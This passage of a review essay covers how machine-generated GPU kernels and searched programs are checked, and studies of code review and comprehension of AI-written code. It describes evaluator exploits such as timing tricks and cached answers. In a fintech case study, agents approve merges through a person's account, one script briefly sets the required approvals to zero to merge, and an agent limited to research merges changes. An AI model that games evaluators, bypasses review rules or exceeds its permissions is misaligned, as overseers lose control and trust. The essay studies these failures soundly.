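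*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas for Huawei's AI chips. Each operation has 20 public and 80 hidden test cases, which vary in size and include extreme values and infinities. The ReLU trick would fail these tests. The evaluator can also repeat the correctness check on new inputs, which would catch code that stores its first answer, but this repeat check is off by default.

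### What isolated timing and code checks miss

Nvidia's evaluator runs each submission in a separate process, fixes the chip's clock speed, clears its cache and moves the data to new memory addresses before every timed run. It also checks that the timing functions haven't been replaced. Each measure blocks a known trick. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that new tricks occasionally appear, so a person reviews any solution before it becomes the standard that later submissions must beat.

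The protection also limits legitimate code, because SOL-ExecBench forbids using several queues at once and CANN Bench restricts it.

Accurate timing can also mislead if the comparison is poor. PyTorch has a setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent Nvidia chips, and KernelBench had left it off. GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times in tests by Zhang and colleagues, mainly because they switched the setting on. A result measured in one configuration also may not hold in another. In another test, one way of combining several steps into a single kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with one number format and 1.70 times with another.

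Automatic checks of the code catch some faults but miss others. Makora's program traces which functions a submission refers to and rejects it if no custom kernel is among them. This catches a kernel that nothing calls but would miss one that is called and only adds zero, so Tehrani and colleagues follow the trace with a language model that reads the code. Language models disagree a good deal when they judge kernels this way. In the audit of 453 kernels, 48 were flagged by at least one judge, and the judges agreed on six of those.

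### Tests inside the real application

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested generated kernels inside the software that would use them. Its 31 tasks came from changes that maintainers had accepted into PyTorch and into vLLM and SGLang, two systems for running language models. Five model configurations, all from March 2026 or earlier, attempted each task. The researchers then ran the projects' unit tests, which check a component on its own, and where possible measured the accuracy and response time of a whole language model using the new kernel.

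On average, 43% of attempts passed all the unit tests, but only 19% succeeded overall. Success required the language model to stay as accurate as before and respond at least 98% as fast as with the human-written kernel, so some of the failures were only slow. But among kernels that passed every unit test, the language model kept its accuracy in only about 48% of cases. That figure is based on few cases, since each configuration passed the unit tests on only 11 to 15 tasks.

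One kernel had to add up a long series of numbers. For speed, it split the series into parts, which the GPU added in whatever order they finished. The order affects the total because computers round. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The kernel's answers therefore varied slightly from run to run, even on identical input. The kernel also rounded its partial sums differently from the original.

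Each error was tiny, and the kernel passed all its unit tests. But a language model runs such a kernel in dozens of layers for each of thousands of words or word fragments, and the errors built up until the model did worse on a set of school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues argue that no unit test could have set the right limit on the error, because the acceptable error depends on how many layers the model has and how long its answers are.

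Testing the whole application also defeats most timing exploits. A separate program measures the time from the request to the answer, so work in an unwatched queue either adds to the measured time or finishes too late and makes the answer wrong. But the test can catch only failures that its workload triggers, so a kernel that fails on an empty group will pass if the workload contains none.

### From benchmark rates to released code

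Companies don't release every candidate that scores well. The matrix kernel and Borg rule that Google found by search had to pass further checks, and AlphaDev's sorting routines went through public review. The benchmark rates describe code before most of these checks, so they don't measure the share of faulty code in data centres.

The share of released code that is faulty depends on how much faulty code the release process catches. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 kernels that reach the process are faulty, and it never rejects a sound one. If it catches 90% of the faulty kernels, 15 remain among the 865 released, or 1.7%. If it catches half, the share is 8.1%. No company whose deployments are public has reported its catch rate. The closest evidence is the audit that found about a dozen wrong kernels among 453, but it came after a benchmark's tests, which were much less thorough than a careful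 release process should be.

Some benchmark conditions make exploits more likely than they would be at a company, and others make them less likely. KernelBench's prompt gives the model the code that generates the test inputs, which makes exploits easier to write. But Zhang and colleagues took the best of only five attempts at each problem, while a long search may try thousands of candidates against the same evaluator, with many more chances to find a flaw in it. Newer models than the ones in these studies may make fewer mistakes but also find subtler exploits, so it is hard to say whether the rates have risen or fallen.

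The kinds of fault are a better guide than the rates. Real use exposes many evaluator exploits quickly. A kernel whose measured speedup came from a timing exploit brings no saving in service, and a ReLU that lets negative numbers through would probably ruin the first model that used it. Measurements after a rollout, like those Google made for Borg, are good at catching such failures. They are much less likely to catch a formula that loses accuracy on unusually large inputs or a constant that is wrong for an empty group. Code with those faults can deliver its promised speedup for months before an unusual input produces a wrong answer.

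## Field studies of code review

A test can reveal that a constant is wrong for an empty group only if some input contains an empty group, but a person reading the code might notice the error without one. Many software teams require someone to review the code this way before a change goes into use. Researchers have studied code review inside companies since at least the 1990s, and recent studies cover changes written by AI coding agents. None of the field studies described here looked at code found by automated search, so applying their findings to such code needs justification.

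### How review works and what it finds

Code review used to be done in meetings. In the formal procedure that Fagan set out in 1976, a group went through the code line by line. Review is now lighter and runs through a tool. An author submits a change with a short description, and the tool shows reviewers which lines changed. The reviewers comment on those lines, the author replies or revises the code, and the reviewers approve the change once they are satisfied.

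Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched 17 people review code and interviewed them, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In each survey, 44% of respondents ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. Yet only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those pointed out small logical errors, such as a missed corner case. Another 29% suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, and a third of these concerned unnecessary or unused code.

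Other researchers found a similar balance. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the findings of nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by university students. About 75% of the findings concerned how easy the program was to understand or change, not what it visibly did. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied inspections at Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment. They classified 60% of issues as matters of readability or coding standards, 22% as false alarms and 18% as true defects. Excluding false alarms, readability and coding standards accounted for 77% of the issues.

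These percentages describe what reviewers reported, not how many defects they missed. Developers had also tested the code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied before it was reviewed, which left fewer functional faults to find. Comments on maintainability are also useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two earlier experiments that compared pairs of programs that did the same job but differed in structure. Changes and repairs took 28% to 36% longer in the program with the worse structure.

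Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers report few deep defects because finding them requires more understanding than anything else in review. Many of the people they interviewed said the main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Questions and answers about what a change meant were the second most common kind of comment. Reviewers also ran the code, sent emails and, 20% to 40% of the time, talked to the author in person. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said people who already knew the files gave different feedback, which was usually deeper.

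### What explains how many defects reviewers find

The Lucent study is unusual because it was an experiment on a real project. Over 18 months, a pool of 11 developers carried out 88 inspections of the code for a new compiler. For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose the reviewers, the number of teams (one or two), the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four), and whether the author would repair the defects found by the first team before the second team began.

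Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that single reviewers did worse than pairs, but that pairs did as well as teams of four. In a later analysis, the size of the code, its function and the particular reviewers accounted for 50% of the variation in how many defects inspections found, while the way the inspection was organised accounted for only 3%. Some of that 50% probably reflects how many defects the code contained to begin with, because the researchers measured defects found per thousand lines without knowing the true total.

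Researchers studying code inspections at Lucent had considered estimating the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 defects, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 40% of the defects the first one found. If that is also the second reviewer's success rate overall, the code has 8/0.4 = 20 defects, of which the two have found 14. But the Lucent inspectors often found completely different defects, so the method didn't work. A lack of overlap suggests that a third reviewer would have found still more.

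What reviewers look for may matter more than the number of reviewers. In another experiment that Porter and Votta describe, students and professional developers inspected written software requirements. Reviewers who followed a procedure for finding one class of defect did better than those who looked for defects in general, and they were no worse at noticing other kinds. Using a checklist gave no advantage.

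Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 Cisco developers reviewed 2,500 changes with a tool made by Smart Bear, which also analyzed the data. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer defects per line in changes of more than 200 lines, and fewer when they read quickly. The article recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at under 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes.

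The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the exact limits is weak. Smart Bear had a tool to sell, and the article refers readers to a book for the statistical methods. Nobody assigned changes to reviewers at random. A very large change might have fewer defects per line because much of it is routine, in which case splitting it up wouldn't reveal more. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, so either the developers often went far beyond the recommended size or a few enormous changes raised the average.

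In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the code's author had written notes to guide the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have checked only that the code matched the notes, not whether it should do what they described. Smart Bear's staff read 300 of these reviews and chose the first explanation, because many reviewers had argued with the notes. That is reasonable evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, but it can't reveal defects that neither the authors nor the reviewers mentioned.

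### Whether reviewers get used to agents

An AI coding agent can write a whole change and submit it as a pull request, GitHub's name for a proposed change to a project. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they "merge" it into the code.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during the first seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviewing to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Overall, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

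Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that after many good experiences people inspect agents' work less and approve it by reflex. The obvious alternative is that the agents improved, as all four in the main analysis received updates during 2025.

Approvals and comments alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 changes early on and 100 later, and approves every sound change and some flawed ones.

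| Period | Sound, approved | Flawed, approved | Flawed, not approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24 | 6 | 70 | 30 |
| Later, if the agents improved | 31 | 6 | 63 | 37 |
| Later, if the reviewer became lax | 24 | 13 | 63 | 37 |

In both cases, approvals rise from 30 to 37, and comments fall by 10% if the reviewer comments only on changes that fail review, and equally often on each. But the lax reviewer approves more than twice as many flawed changes as before. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which changes were flawed, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

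The other evidence doesn't rule out that the agents improved. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But better agents would also raise approval of agents' changes without raising approval of human-written ones. A statistical model attributed the trend to each reviewer's growing experience and almost none of it to the date. Since each reviewer's experience grows with time, the model had little information to separate the two effects. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, as they would if they were seeing fewer flaws.

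Comments fell by 22%, more than the 10% in the example. The difference could reflect less effort by reviewers, fewer flaws in each flawed change, or a heavier workload. The median wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

Researchers could test whether habituation makes review worse by mixing changes with known faults into a reviewer's work at the beginning and end of a year and comparing how many the reviewer caught. Without that evidence, a team would be wise to treat habituation as a risk, but it shouldn't assume that a rising approval rate means worse review.

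### Who reviews agents' changes

Agents' changes also differ from human ones in who reviews them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in the same projects. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of human ones. But among changes that received any review, people reviewed only 8.1% of agents' changes without AI reviewers, compared with 25.2% of human ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human changes.

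*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,860 projects and found that 50.2% of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human changes. But the share of agents' merged changes that had no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human changes.

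Agarwal and colleagues note that this trend is the opposite of habituation. Both trends could be real, because a project can review more changes while each reviewer reads less closely. The periods studied also barely overlap, since the habituation data end in July 2025. Projects seem to have been selective about which changes they left unreviewed. Among those that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

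Whether agents' changes get less independent review depends on who counts as the author. The table gives averages across projects for the whole period, so the first row is well above the rate for February 2026.

| People who reviewed the merged change | Agents' changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
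| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had independent review (the sum of the last three rows), compared with 48.0% of human changes (the sum of the last two). If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. The records therefore support opposite conclusions about whether agents' changes get independent review more often than human changes, and more records of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

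The share of agents' changes that received no recorded review also depends on the choice of projects. It was 61% in Duma and colleagues' full sample and 29% in the projects that also had human changes to compare. They counted any change without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read and approved it without commenting.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds don't necessarily mean better review. People may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more fixing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that records from code repositories give little insight into how individual reviewers judge a change.

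### Approvals at a fintech company

An approval from a person's account doesn't always come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an example at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji, its technical lead, was preparing the company for a security audit. To show that a second person had checked every change, the company required approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding automatic updates of outside libraries, all 263 merges into the main code between 3 and 16 October 2026 met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account.

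The agents had no accounts of their own and used people's. One agent would read an engineer's change, confirm that the automatic checks had passed, and approve it from Manji's account. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. On GitHub, each case looked like one person checking another's code. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which, so it is now impossible to say how many of the 71 approvals lacked a human decision.

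Manji's account could also change the rule, and so could the agents using it. On 29 September, before the company began enforcing the rule consistently, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two changes.

The company's two other engineers described some of what the records leave out. One had agents read each change and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. This engineer read much of the changed code but not every line. Both said that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. In one case, this exposed a test that failed in three of five runs even though the automatic checks had passed. One of the engineers approved two changes on condition that a fix was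 made, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and an agent-operated account merged both changes without the fix.

The study covers one company with three engineers, and Manji directed the agents, wrote the study and manages the two people who answered its questions. The 27% figure is unlikely to hold elsewhere, but the ambiguity behind it can arise wherever agents use people's accounts. Manji proposes giving agents separate identities and counting only people's approvals.

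### Reviewing code that has no author

Searched code is often short, which should make it easier to review, but it is too dense for the recommended pace. The Borg rule fits on one line, and even the 143-line compiler rule is under the 200 lines recommended after the Cisco study. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would finish a ten-line rule in 72 seconds. The packing rule c14 is only a few lines long, and Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find out what it did.

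Reviewers often notice unused code and misleading names, which is useful because searched programs have plenty of both. When a reviewer suggests deleting an unused branch from human-written code, the author usually knows whether that is safe, but with searched code someone has to investigate first.

Reviewers at Microsoft found the reason for a change hard to understand even when they could ask the author in person. Code found by search has no author to ask, but the people who ran the search can answer some questions, such as which inputs the evaluator used and how the score changes when a particular line is removed. They can also study the code before submitting it, as AlphaDev's team did. If they don't, the reviewers have to study it themselves or approve code they don't understand.

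Rahman and colleagues call this kind of leftover work "reviewability debt". The 239 practitioners they surveyed wanted AI-written changes to come with a rationale, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would look after the code once it was merged, but they didn't reject such changes on principle. A team that uses search can supply the evidence and the responsible person, but there may be no rationale for each line.

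A language model could write notes explaining a machine-discovered program, but the Cisco notes suggest a risk. If those notes did help, it was because authors caught mistakes while retracing their own steps. A model asked to explain a finished program has no such steps to retrace, although it may still notice errors. Its notes could also lead reviewers to check only that the code matches the explanation.

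Someone who knows the surrounding system can still ask good questions about unfamiliar code, as LLVM's maintainers did about AlphaDev's routines.

If habituation is real, it is probably a greater risk for kernels that a search regenerates for each new chip than for a scheduling rule that a company replaces once a year. Faults that depend on rare inputs can stay hidden for months, so a reviewer could approve dozens of kernels without hearing of a mistake, even if several were wrong.

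Field records can't show what share of those mistakes a reviewer would catch, because nobody knows how many the code contained. For a better test, researchers could take the faulty kernels from the audit by Zhang and colleagues, such as the one that matched targets to rows instead of columns, and mix them with sound ones. They could then count how many faults experienced reviewers find, with and without a description of the inputs the evaluator used.

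## Experiments on how well people understand code they did not write

In an experiment, researchers can plant faults in code and count how many a reader finds, which they can't do with field records. Most of the recent experiments are about code from AI assistants. People prompt for that code and often edit it, so they know it better than an engineer knows the output of an automated search.

### Ways to measure comprehension

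Researchers usually measure comprehension in one of four ways, which the table applies to the one-line Borg scheduling rule.

| Test | Example with the Borg rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find planted errors | Someone has changed a plus sign to a minus | Readers may just remember the original, or be unable to tell an error from an odd choice |
| Predict the output | Which of two machines gets the job? | Careful arithmetic gives the answer without any grasp of the purpose |
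| Make a change | Add a check for jobs that request no CPU | Trial and error, or an AI assistant, can produce a change that passes the tests |
| Answer questions | Why does the rule prefer the roomier machine? | A good guess can earn marks, and the questions cover only what the examiner thought of |

Planting errors in code is a poor way to test how well people understand heuristics found by search. A reader can recognize a swapped sign in an invoice calculation as an error. But if someone changed the cube in the packing rule c14 to a fourth power, no reader could tell whether that was an error without running the rule and scoring it.

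Being able to change a program is a much weaker test of understanding now that AI assistants can write the change. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without the assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and finished the first part in half the time. On questions about the application afterwards, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed nine tests but got no marks for predicting what would happen if a piece of code were removed, which is the kind of prediction anyone simplifying a program found by automated search has to make.

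A study of 15 people could easily miss a moderate effect. All participants also used Copilot second, after half an hour with the same application, so their familiarity with it may have hidden a loss of understanding.

### Self-written, generated and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig), published in November 2026, reports a larger experiment that used planted errors. The researchers recruited students, academic staff and professional developers who knew Java, and 35 of them finished. The three small tasks were removing a line break from the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition.

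Participants believed that the study was about code quality and speed, so they had no reason to memorise anything. Once a solution passed the tests, the experimenter inserted four errors by hand, such as a negated condition or a number shifted by one. A ready-made solution to the third task had five such errors. Participants then searched for the errors with the task description beside the code but no other tools.

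| | Self-written | Generated with the assistant | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors that people said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People spent 20% less time on code they had written themselves than on code they had generated, and found 11% more errors in it. They found 124 of 140 errors in their own code and 112 in the generated code, a difference of about one error for every three people. Oertel and colleagues also combined speed and accuracy into the number of seconds per error found. Using a statistical model, they estimated that this number was 22% lower for self-written code, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

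Memory seems to explain most of the gap. Going by the shares in the table, participants remembered roughly 74 of the errors they found in their own code and 38 of those in generated code. They found the rest, about 50 in their own code and 74 in generated code, in other ways, so there is no sign that people reasoned better about code they had written, though someone who remembered a line might also have worked it out. The researchers acknowledge that they may have measured recall more than comprehension. Participants searched for errors in the same session as they programmed, whereas an engineer who returns to a rule a year later will remember much less of it.

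On these small tasks, using the assistant cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and the search for errors then took only 30 seconds longer. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program, but the experiment couldn't test this.

The assistant was also fairly weak by current standards. It was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in ten trials it never solved the grade task on the first attempt. Participants had to find and correct its mistakes, which probably taught them something about the code. A stronger model would leave them less to correct, although its code might be closer to what they expected.

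People also took longer to find each error if they kept more of the assistant's code or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, especially if they did both. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the pattern may arise because weaker programmers rely more on an assistant.

The unseen condition is the closest comparison for searched code, because an engineer who starts a search doesn't normally work through the program as it develops. Readers in that condition missed a third of the errors, although they chose to stop after about four minutes. Unlike the reviewer of a scheduling rule, they had a description of the correct behaviour and knew there were errors to find.

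### Learning with an assistant

Understanding a program also takes background knowledge, such as how a library or a processor behaves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire that knowledge when an assistant helps them. They gave 52 developers two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

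The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). (The paper states a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%.) The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, probably because people without the assistant had encountered and fixed more errors. It was smallest on questions about reading code, the skill a reviewer uses most directly.

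Scores varied widely among people who had the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without it.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether assistants harm understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension. They also cite a study in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their own code than those who used a chatbot.

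How people use an assistant may matter more than whether they have one, which would help reconcile these results. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were mostly among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Among the students with Copilot, those who understood the application better went back 4.7 times as often as the others to inspect code they had just written. But people in all these studies chose their own way of working, so the pattern may partly reflect abler people asking more questions and checking more.

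### Code labelled as machine-written

Readers may also treat code differently depending on who they think wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. In two of the files, a highlighted header attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. All the code came from human-written projects, with some faults added by the researchers. The same passages were labelled as AI-generated for some participants but not for others.

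People looked longer at labelled passages, by about 15 seconds (60%) for one passage of 25 lines and about 5 seconds (a third) for a denser one of six lines. The increase was negligible for very short passages. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points. Short jumps usually indicate close, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. That conclusion is debatable, because rereading a passage at the same pace is also a way of being thorough.

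The researchers did not score whether the additional time helped people find the faults, which would be better evidence. The label also combined a statement that a machine wrote the code, highlighting that drew attention, and a prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompt either to check the code against it or to understand the code.

In an interview afterwards, a game developer said that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI did. That suspicion would be useful with code found by automated search, where an odd line may have no purpose. But it might fade over months of routine approvals, since there are signs that reviewers get used to agents' work.

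### Small patterns that mislead readers

Some misunderstandings of code depend more on how it is written than on who wrote it. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Gopstein and colleagues asked 73 people to work out the output of short C programs. Some programs contained a small pattern taken from notoriously confusing code, and others did the same thing more plainly. People made significantly more mistakes on the programs with the pattern.

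One of the files in the eye-tracking experiment has a good example. A function that converts Celsius to Kelvin ends by returning

`celsius + 273.15 if not interval else celsius`

An "interval" here is a difference between two temperatures, which needs no conversion. Python applies the condition to the whole sum, so an interval of 20 degrees gives 20. A reader who applies the condition only to 273.15 would expect 20 + 20, or 40. The mistake would be harmless in this function, because an earlier line already deals with intervals, so the second check never matters. The function is also wrongly described as converting to Fahrenheit.

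Evolved rules can contain patterns that even an experienced programmer would misread. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) used genetic programming to find rules for scheduling jobs in a factory, with division by zero defined to give 1. One rule divides the time a machine has been waiting by the number of operations in its queue. After a wait of 50 time units, the result is 25 with two operations in the queue, 50 with one, and 1 with none. Anyone following the trend would expect the empty queue to give the highest value.

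None of these studies counted how often such patterns occur in code found by search. Language models imitate ordinary code, so their programs probably contain fewer of these patterns than evolved formulas do. Familiar-looking code can still mislead readers, as the names in the Borg rule do.

### Explanations of evolved rules

EvoSpeak uses ChatGPT 4.0 to describe evolved rules in plain words and to write starting rules for the next search. Xu and colleagues argue that the descriptions make rules more transparent and easier to trust, but they report no test with readers. They print one example of ChatGPT's output, which readers can check against the rules it describes.

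In the model's description, a rule called i3 "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". Slack is the time a job can spare before its deadline. The rule uses transport time, along with processing times and the state of the queue, but it contains neither slack nor the due date, so moving a job's deadline could not change the job's score.

A second rule, i4, supposedly "balances waiting time, job weight, and remaining work". All three do appear in it. But so does the length of the queue minus itself, which is always 0, and a processing time divided by itself, which is always 1. The explanation mentions neither. They look like introns, yet the zero has an effect. Evolved rules in this system are built only from measurements such as queue length, with no plain numbers, so a rule that needs a zero has to construct one. With the zero written plainly, one part of i4 is

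min((*wait* − *weight*) × (max(*wait*, *work*) + *weight* + *age*), 0)

where *wait* is how long the machine has been waiting, *work* is the job's remaining work, and *age* is its time in the system. The second bracket is always positive. Once the wait is at least as long as the job's weight, the product can't be negative and the whole part equals 0, whatever the remaining work. Weights are 1, 2 or 4, while a single operation takes roughly 7 to 100 time units, so even a short wait is enough. Remaining work also appears elsewhere in i4, but in this part it rarely counts. An engineer who deleted the zero as junk would change the rule, and the explanation gives no warning of that.

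### Testing whether an explanation is true

The simplest test is to change one input that the explanation mentions, keep the others fixed, and see whether the output changes in the expected direction. The description of i3 fails this test because changing the slack does not change the output.

An explanation should also predict decisions on new cases. One wrong prediction is enough to reject it. For example, an explanation based on the misleading names in the Borg rule predicts machine A in the earlier example, but the code chooses the roomier C. Correct predictions are weaker evidence, because an explanation can be right about a thousand ordinary jobs and wrong about one that requests almost no CPU. The test cases should therefore include extremes.

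A third test rebuilds the code from the explanation. Qiao and colleagues describe its use in teaching. Students explain a program in words, a language model writes a program from those words, and the result shows how complete the explanation was. Researchers could do the same with Herrmann and Pallez's summary of c14 and count how often the rebuilt rule and the original choose different bins. However, the model may fill gaps in the explanation from its training. If the explanation calls a rule "a kind of best fit", the model may write ordinary best fit and leave out the rest.

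These tests show whether an explanation describes what the code does. Testing a claim about why the code performs well also requires an ablation, which removes the feature said to be responsible and checks whether the score falls.

### Tools for following a search

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for understanding an LLM-driven search while it runs. The tool draws a map of the programs, flags any that score at least 15% better than their parent, summarises the strategies, and has a language model explain code on request. Users can suggest an idea, combine two programs or exclude one from further use.

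Twelve people, mostly graduate students, tried EvoMaestro and an existing interface on searches of about 50 programs. With EvoMaestro, they rated their understanding at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 5 for the existing interface, and reported less mental effort and frustration. They did not rate their success at the tasks any higher. Liang and colleagues could have scored the answers, since the tasks included describing the main strategies and finding programs that exploited the evaluator. They report no such scores, so it is unknown whether participants understood more with EvoMaestro.

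Such ratings carry some information. In the experiment with planted errors, each additional point in people's ratings of their own understanding was associated with about 20% less time per error found. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated their self-written and generated code the same. They were also rating their understanding of code they had worked on, whereas EvoMaestro's users were partly judging a language model's explanation of the code. Liang and colleagues warn that the model's explanations "may be plausible yet incorrect", and a convincing but incorrect explanation could raise a rating as much as a correct one.

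A demonstration with one of the paper's authors gives better evidence of understanding. He noticed that the best program so far never ran for more than 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and told the model to keep searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. His diagnosis led to a correct prediction, although he based it on recorded running times rather than an explanation of the code.

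None of these studies measured how well people understand searched code that is in service. EvoMaestro's users studied searched programs, but only on practice problems, and the other experiments with readers used code written by people or assistants. Herrmann and Pallez's analysis of c14 comes closer, but it shows what two researchers could work out with time to run experiments, which may be much more than an engineer could work out during an outage. The Borg rule would suit an experiment because it is short and public and has run in data centres for years. Researchers could ask engineers to predict which machine the rule will choose for unusual jobs, then to add the missing check for zero CPU.

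## Proofs and restricted languages

Readers in these experiments missed many errors even in short programs. This matters less when engineers can verify the code's behaviour on every possible input, either by testing every case or by having a machine check a proof. They then don't need to follow the code line by line, but someone still has to decide what to check.

### A complete check by hand

A routine can sort three values in three steps. It compares the second and third values and swaps them if they are out of order, does the same with the first and second, then with the second and third again. Because it only compares values with each other and swaps them, it treats 5, 2, 9 exactly as it treats 50, 20, 90. Testing each possible order once is therefore enough.

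Three different values can arrive in 6 orders. If exactly two are equal, the other can be in any of 3 positions and can be larger or smaller than the pair, which adds 6 more. In the last pattern, all three are equal.

| Input | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
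| 2, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

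Every row ends in order and keeps the values it started with, so the routine is correct for all inputs. Step 3 changes the result in only three rows, those where the first value is larger than both others. A simplifier whose tests lacked those rows would delete step 3.

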